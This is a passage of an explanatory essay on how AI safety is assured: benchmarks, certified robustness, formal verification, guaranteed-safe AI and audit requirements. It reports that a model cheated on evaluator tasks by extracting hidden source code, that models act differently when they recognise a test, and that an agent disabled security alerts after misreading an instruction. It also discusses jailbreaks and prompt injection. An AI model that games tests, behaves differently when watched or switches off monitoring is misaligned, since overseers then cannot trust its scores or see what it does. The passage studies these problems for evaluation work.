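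Part of the fall in accuracy may come from selecting only problems the model had already solved. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, whatever the numbers are. Its accuracy on the selected problems is 100%, because they were selected for having been solved, but its accuracy on the new versions will be about 90%. The rest of the fall could be because the model had memorised the published problems, or because the new numbers make the problems harder for it.

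Barker and colleagues cite a finding that reordering the answer choices in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, can also change a model's ranking by up to eight places.

Such instability may matter less once a model has mastered a task. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine models 24 versions of each question, with changes such as new wording, different worked examples or stray characters. They measured how often a model gave the same answer to all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. They conclude that researchers may need to give robustness less separate attention.

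That conclusion goes further than the evidence. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, they answered consistently on 81% to 94% of reviews, much better than the 33% to 54% expected if errors were independent, but the other 6% to 19% of reviews got more than one answer. On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models whose accuracy differed by one point had consistency rates of 78% and 56%. The experiment also used only open-weight models and mild changes, so it does not show how well a model withstands an attacker.

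A model can also raise its score by cheating. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR warns that the result depends heavily on how evaluators detect and treat such attempts. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks without cheating, cheats on another 20 and fails the rest. Its score is 80% if cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure, and 75% if the evaluators leave those tasks out.

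### What the model is told about the test

Scores can also depend on what a model treats as the test's purpose. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied agents that encounter warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling the agent only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right objective and naming the wrong one moved results substantially in opposite directions.

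*AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test checked whether it respected warnings, but only 18% of the time when told that the same test checked its resistance to prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads).

A more exact calculation would not remove this problem. Even if a tree search could handle such long tasks, it would correctly give a high probability of success for one version of the prompt and a low one for the other, and the evaluator would still have to decide which version resembles real use.

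In other cases, mentioning a test makes a model behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) ran two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". Cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice describes the findings as very tentative, and this comparison used only one environment. The added line also hints at what the test is for, so the result does not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's finding that merely announcing an evaluation changes little.

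Developers can measure how often a model recognises a test without learning how this affects the score. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that test awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether, or by how much, this made the model look safer than it is.

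### What benchmarks can test and proofs cannot

Despite these problems, benchmarks can test many properties that nobody can yet prove, such as robustness to natural changes that have no formula. To prove that a cancer classifier works at any hospital, someone would have to define every image that a hospital's staining and scanning could produce. Researchers can test the classifier at one new hospital using only labelled slides from that hospital.

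Benchmarks also work on models far too large for a verifier. AdvBench, for instance, can test any chatbot that accepts text, including all its filters and instructions. Statistical bounds on failure rates have the same advantage.

Testing can also reveal failures that nobody thought to specify. Brinsa describes an OpenAI agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. Someone would have had to think of this mistake before they could prove that the agent would avoid it, but a person reading the agent's record could notice it without having anticipated it.

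A fixed benchmark can miss such failures too, because its judge checks only for the behaviour it was designed to detect. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* therefore takes real conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details, and simulates how a new model would behave in them. This makes the test more realistic and can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each.

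### Whether certified robustness makes a system secure

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They start by noting that a certificate measures a distance within which the classifier's answer cannot change. Papers often describe this as a distance within which no adversarial example exists, but that is correct only if the classifier's original answer is right. When the classifier is in use, nobody has the label needed to check that answer.

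Certified accuracy on labelled test images gives developers a lower limit on the share of future images from the same source that the classifier will get right under every permitted change. They don't need to label the future images to get this limit. The limit is useful for assessing security, although it doesn't identify which future images are safe.

Wrong answers can have certificates too, even on images that an attacker has already altered. Cullen and colleagues therefore conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a user can act on.

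Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate is no evidence that an image is genuine if the attacker has no limit. Their claim is too strong if the attacker has a known limit, because a certificate whose radius is at least as large as that limit rules out a successful attack. Certificates can also be informative about ordinary errors. In the ImageNet test of Zargarbashi and colleagues, for example, 80% of the certified answers were correct.

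They add that certificates may help attackers by showing where no successful alteration exists, and recommend sharing certificates only with people who have trusted access. That is sensible, but it does little against a white-box attacker, who has the whole model and can compute the certificate, though the guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows.

Another of their objections is that attackers need not respect the distance used in the certificate. Suppose an image has d values and a certificate of radius r in ℓp distance. For an attacker whose changes are limited in ℓq distance, the certificate covers changes up to size

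min( d^(1/q − 1/p), 1 ) × r

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (d = 3,072). If all of them can change at once, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers changes of only up to 0.5/√3,072 ≈ 0.009 per value, or about 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

The formula also partly answers the objection, because evaluators can use it to report what a certificate covers under another distance. But it doesn't help with rotations or stickers, which can exceed any small limit of this kind. The objection still applies to such attacks until someone certifies a more suitable perturbation set.

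Cullen and colleagues argue that words such as "certified" and "guaranteed" lead people to expect too much. A company that believes its model is safe may neglect other protections, which would make the certificate "security theater". They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and accept that certificates can improve security. But they think misplaced confidence is likely to cancel the benefit, especially when decision-makers don't understand the technical limits.

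This is plausible, but they do not measure how people interpret certificates, and their closest evidence comes from studies of how people understand privacy guarantees. Benchmark scores can be misunderstood too. Brinsa describes safety scores being reused in sales presentations and approval memos, where readers no longer know what the tests covered. The risk of misunderstanding is a good reason to state the perturbation set with every certificate, but not a reason to prefer a benchmark.

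### Coverage, strength, cost, access and ways of failing

A weak attack makes a system look more robust than it is, while a loose but sound proof makes it look less robust. A benchmark can err in either direction. For example, some OpenAI models did worse in tests than in real use.

The computing demands of certification methods are hard to compare because the methods use computing power differently. Cullen and colleagues explain that smoothing requires many runs of the model, but evaluators can spread these over many processors, and each run needs only enough memory for the model. Interval bounds usually take a single pass but need far more memory. Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than smoothing, but they work with fewer kinds of network and often give smaller certificates. The verification competition does not include smoothing or Lipschitz methods, so its results can't establish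 which method gives the best guarantees for the computing power it uses.

| Method | What it covers | Strongest claim | Cost | Access needed | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | A list of test cases, for almost any system | The system's score on those cases | One run and one judgement per case | Ability to send inputs | Leaked questions, cheating, or a model that behaves differently in tests |
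| Attack or red teaming | Inputs that the search reaches | A demonstrated failure | Often hundreds of steps per image, or experts' time | Weights for gradient attacks; otherwise only outputs | The search misses failures |
| Bound from random tests | Inputs from the test source, on average | A limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence level | 299 clean tests for a limit of 1%; 299,572 for 1 in 100,000 (95% confidence) | Ability to send inputs | Real inputs differ, tests are not independent, or the judge makes mistakes |
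| Randomized smoothing | Every change within a radius of one input | The smoothed answer stays the same, usually with 99.9% confidence | 110 seconds per ImageNet image in the original experiments | Outputs on noisy copies; usually training with noise | The radius is too small for real changes |
| Lipschitz bound | Every change within a radius of one input | The answer stays the same | One run per input after computing the bound | Weights; usually special training | The bound is too loose, or rounding makes it false |
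| Verification of a set | Every input in the set | The property holds without exception | From under a second to more than 1,000 seconds per problem | Weights, and a network the verifier can handle | No answer in time, a bug or rounding error, or a set that leaves out real changes |

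## Guarantees for whole systems, and what audits and standards ask for

A proof about a model's output can't establish whether the whole system will cause harm. If the customer-service assistant can issue refunds, a faulty payment program could send money to the wrong account even when the model's answer was correct. A working payment program could also block a refund that the model should not have requested. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues therefore want guarantees for the whole system, including the software, the hardware and the effects on the outside world.

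### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with the same parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

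The world model has to include every future effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where feasible. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The definition also allows a weaker result, an estimated bound that converges on a correct one as computing time grows but can still be too low when the computation stops.

Their case against relying on tests alone includes the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months and whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release. They do accept that testing can give an estimate of the failure rate. If a car drives a million miles without intervention, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. "Probably" is weak here, because a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without intervention.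 At 95% confidence, the upper limit is about three failures per million miles.

Combining parts can give much lower limits on the failure rate. Suppose the assistant's model answers 1% of messages harmfully and a separate filter misses 1% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer gets through for one message in 10,000. But if the messages that cause the model to fail also cause the filter to fail, the rate could be as high as 1%.

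### Trying the proposal on the assistant

Developers can enforce a specification such as "no customer gets more than £100 in refunds in a day unless an employee approves" with a gate, a short program between the language model and the payment service. The gate adds up each customer's refunds and blocks any that would exceed the limit. The world model has to cover the payment service, the clock and the approval records. It can include every possible request from the language model at any time, so the proof needs no assumptions about jailbreaks.

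The wording needs care even here. A limit of £100 per refund would allow fifty refunds of £100 in one afternoon.

"Give no harmful answer" is far harder to guarantee. The specification has to define harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise. The world model has to predict what customers do with an answer. Suppose it uses a figure of at most 2% for the share of harmful answers that lead to an injury, and tests have shown that at most 0.57% of messages get a harmful answer. The verifier correctly multiplies the two and reports at most one injury per 8,800 messages. If 20% of harmful answers really lead to an injury, the reported limit is ten times too low, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

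Critics argue from cases like this that the proof is the easy part and that most of the risk is in the world model and the specification. Let b be the limit the verifier proves and w the probability that the world model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters. Then

P(harm) ≤ b + w

With b at one in a million and w at 1%, the total is about 1%, and a better proof would hardly change it.

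Evidence from ordinary software supports the critics. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI system that had to translate into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and a prover can derive anything from an impossible condition, including 51. The paper also cites a benchmark in which leading models wrote formal descriptions of real software. The descriptions scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

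Dalrymple and colleagues reply that tests also rest on strong assumptions, above all that the test inputs resemble those the system receives in use. A written world model at least lets other people inspect the assumptions. They suggest using several world models or specifications when no single one is clearly right, which helps unless they all share the same mistake.

A cautious world model can also make w small. The gate's world model makes no prediction about customers or the language model, so it can't be wrong about either. But this works only if the system can still do something useful under worst-case assumptions. If the world model allows for the possibility that customers do anything with an answer, almost no medical advice is provably harmless, and the assistant would have to say nothing. The proposal therefore looks strong for actions that a gate can block on simple grounds, but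 weak for open-ended advice.

ARIA, the British government research agency that employed Dalrymple when the paper appeared, has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical digital and physical systems. A call for cybersecurity projects is open. The theory teams are designing languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proofs. A project on verifying neural networks has closed, and one at Oxford on certifying AI agents is still active.

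### AI-written proofs about ordinary code

AI can already write proofs about software on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and check for crashes. For 239 such tests, Claude proved that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proof checker Rocq confirmed the proofs.

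The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

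The proofs do not rule out other bugs, and they cover only the parts of each library that the tests use. "Exits normally" is also a modest property. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. (Claude proved more about the zlib compression code in the Linux kernel, which it checked against the published specification.)

The proofs also assume a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's own remark that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different system library. Leip's team has a proof for an x86 program, but it assumes one specific processor and does not rule out a crash during startup.

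Code outside a proof can still fail. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes how a search for bugs in a verified version of zlib found a memory error in the unverified software that runs it. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) recommends that anyone who calls software "formally verified" also name the properties proved and the parts taken on trust.

Richer properties can also be proved. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that code from the messaging app Signal protects the secrecy and authenticity of messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, whose validity depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, exclude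 key generation and assume that the underlying cryptography is secure.

### Why cheap proofs about code do not cover a network's behaviour

The program that runs a language model is ordinary code. An AI prover could plausibly show that this code never crashes and that it multiplies matrices correctly, whatever numbers they contain. But the proof would hold equally for a safe model and for one trained to give harmful answers, because the same code can run both with only the numbers changed.

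A proof that separates the two models has to take their weights into account. Programmers usually have a reason why their code works, such as a length check before a copy, and a prover can reconstruct that reason. Training produces billions of weights with no such explanation, so verifiers for networks have to compute bounds and split cases, which quickly becomes too slow on large models.

Fuzz tests also have a ready-made specification, "does not crash", whereas nobody has an exact definition of a harmless answer. And the statement we want to prove may be false. If some prompt gets a harmful answer from the assistant, no prover can show that every answer is harmless, however easy proofs become.

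Proofs that are easy to produce are more useful for the code around a model, such as the refund gate. They could also help with the programs that verify networks, whose bugs have already led to false certificates.

### What auditors and regulators accept

An audit has a wider purpose than a test, because the auditor has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient for a stated claim. Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and derived 43 requirements for frameworks that audit robustness. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements, and 81% of the ratings were in agreement or strong agreement. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers. This requirement matters for the assistant if the company rents its language model, because a supplier's update can make a certificate for the old version irrelevant.

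The framework does not prescribe a method, so test results, proofs, monitoring records and documentation can all count as evidence, depending on what the auditor has access to. Practitioners rated the requirements as relevant, but Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet evaluated them in real audits.

ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, also leaves the choice of method open. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, sorts the methods into statistical, formal and empirical, with trials and expert judgement among the empirical ones. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods. A third part, on statistical methods, was still in development in 2025. Part 2 suits the road-sign classifier, while statistical and empirical methods are the realistic choice for the assistant's answers.

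Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. It names threats such as adversarial examples and tampering with training data, but sets no numerical threshold and does not require a proof. Providers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

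These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). An ordinary customer-service assistant is not on the high-risk list, and cars have their own EU rules, so Article 15 would not apply directly to either the assistant or the road-sign classifier. Their developers could still use it as a guide.

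### Writing the assistant's claim in separate parts

Suppose the assistant's evaluators have a machine-checked proof of the refund gate. They also drew 3,000 customer messages at random from September's traffic, one per customer, and had people read the answers, none of which was harmful. The 520 AdvBench prompts produced no harmful answer. Experts then spent 40 hours attacking the assistant and found two jailbreaks, which the filter now blocks. An honest claim keeps these results apart:

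| Status | Claim | What it assumes | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | No customer gets more than £100 in refunds in a day without an employee's approval, whatever the model outputs | Every refund passes through the gate; the processor and payment service match their models; approvals are genuine | A change to the gate, the processor or the payment service |
| Statistically bounded | At most 0.1% of messages from September's source get a harmful answer (95% confidence) | The draws are independent; the readers recognise harm | A new model, new instructions or a new filter; a change in what customers ask |
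| Tested only | No harmful answer to 520 listed prompts; two jailbreaks found in 40 hours, both now blocked | The judge was right about these answers | A new model, new instructions or a new filter |
| Not claimed | Anything about attacks that nobody tried | – | – |

The AdvBench result belongs under "tested only" because those prompts are not a random sample of customers' messages.

The parts also stop being valid at different times. If the company replaces the language model, the proof about refunds still holds because it doesn't depend on the model, but the evaluators have to repeat everything else. If customers start asking different questions, that affects only the statistical limit. Allowing for a shift of up to one percentage point raises the limit from 0.1% to 1.1%, so the company needs to keep monitoring its traffic, much as NIST advises for new attacks.

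An attacker who finds a third jailbreak can get harmful answers despite the 0.1% limit, but the jailbreak won't get them more than £100 a day from one account. They could still open ten accounts, which the specification does not forbid.
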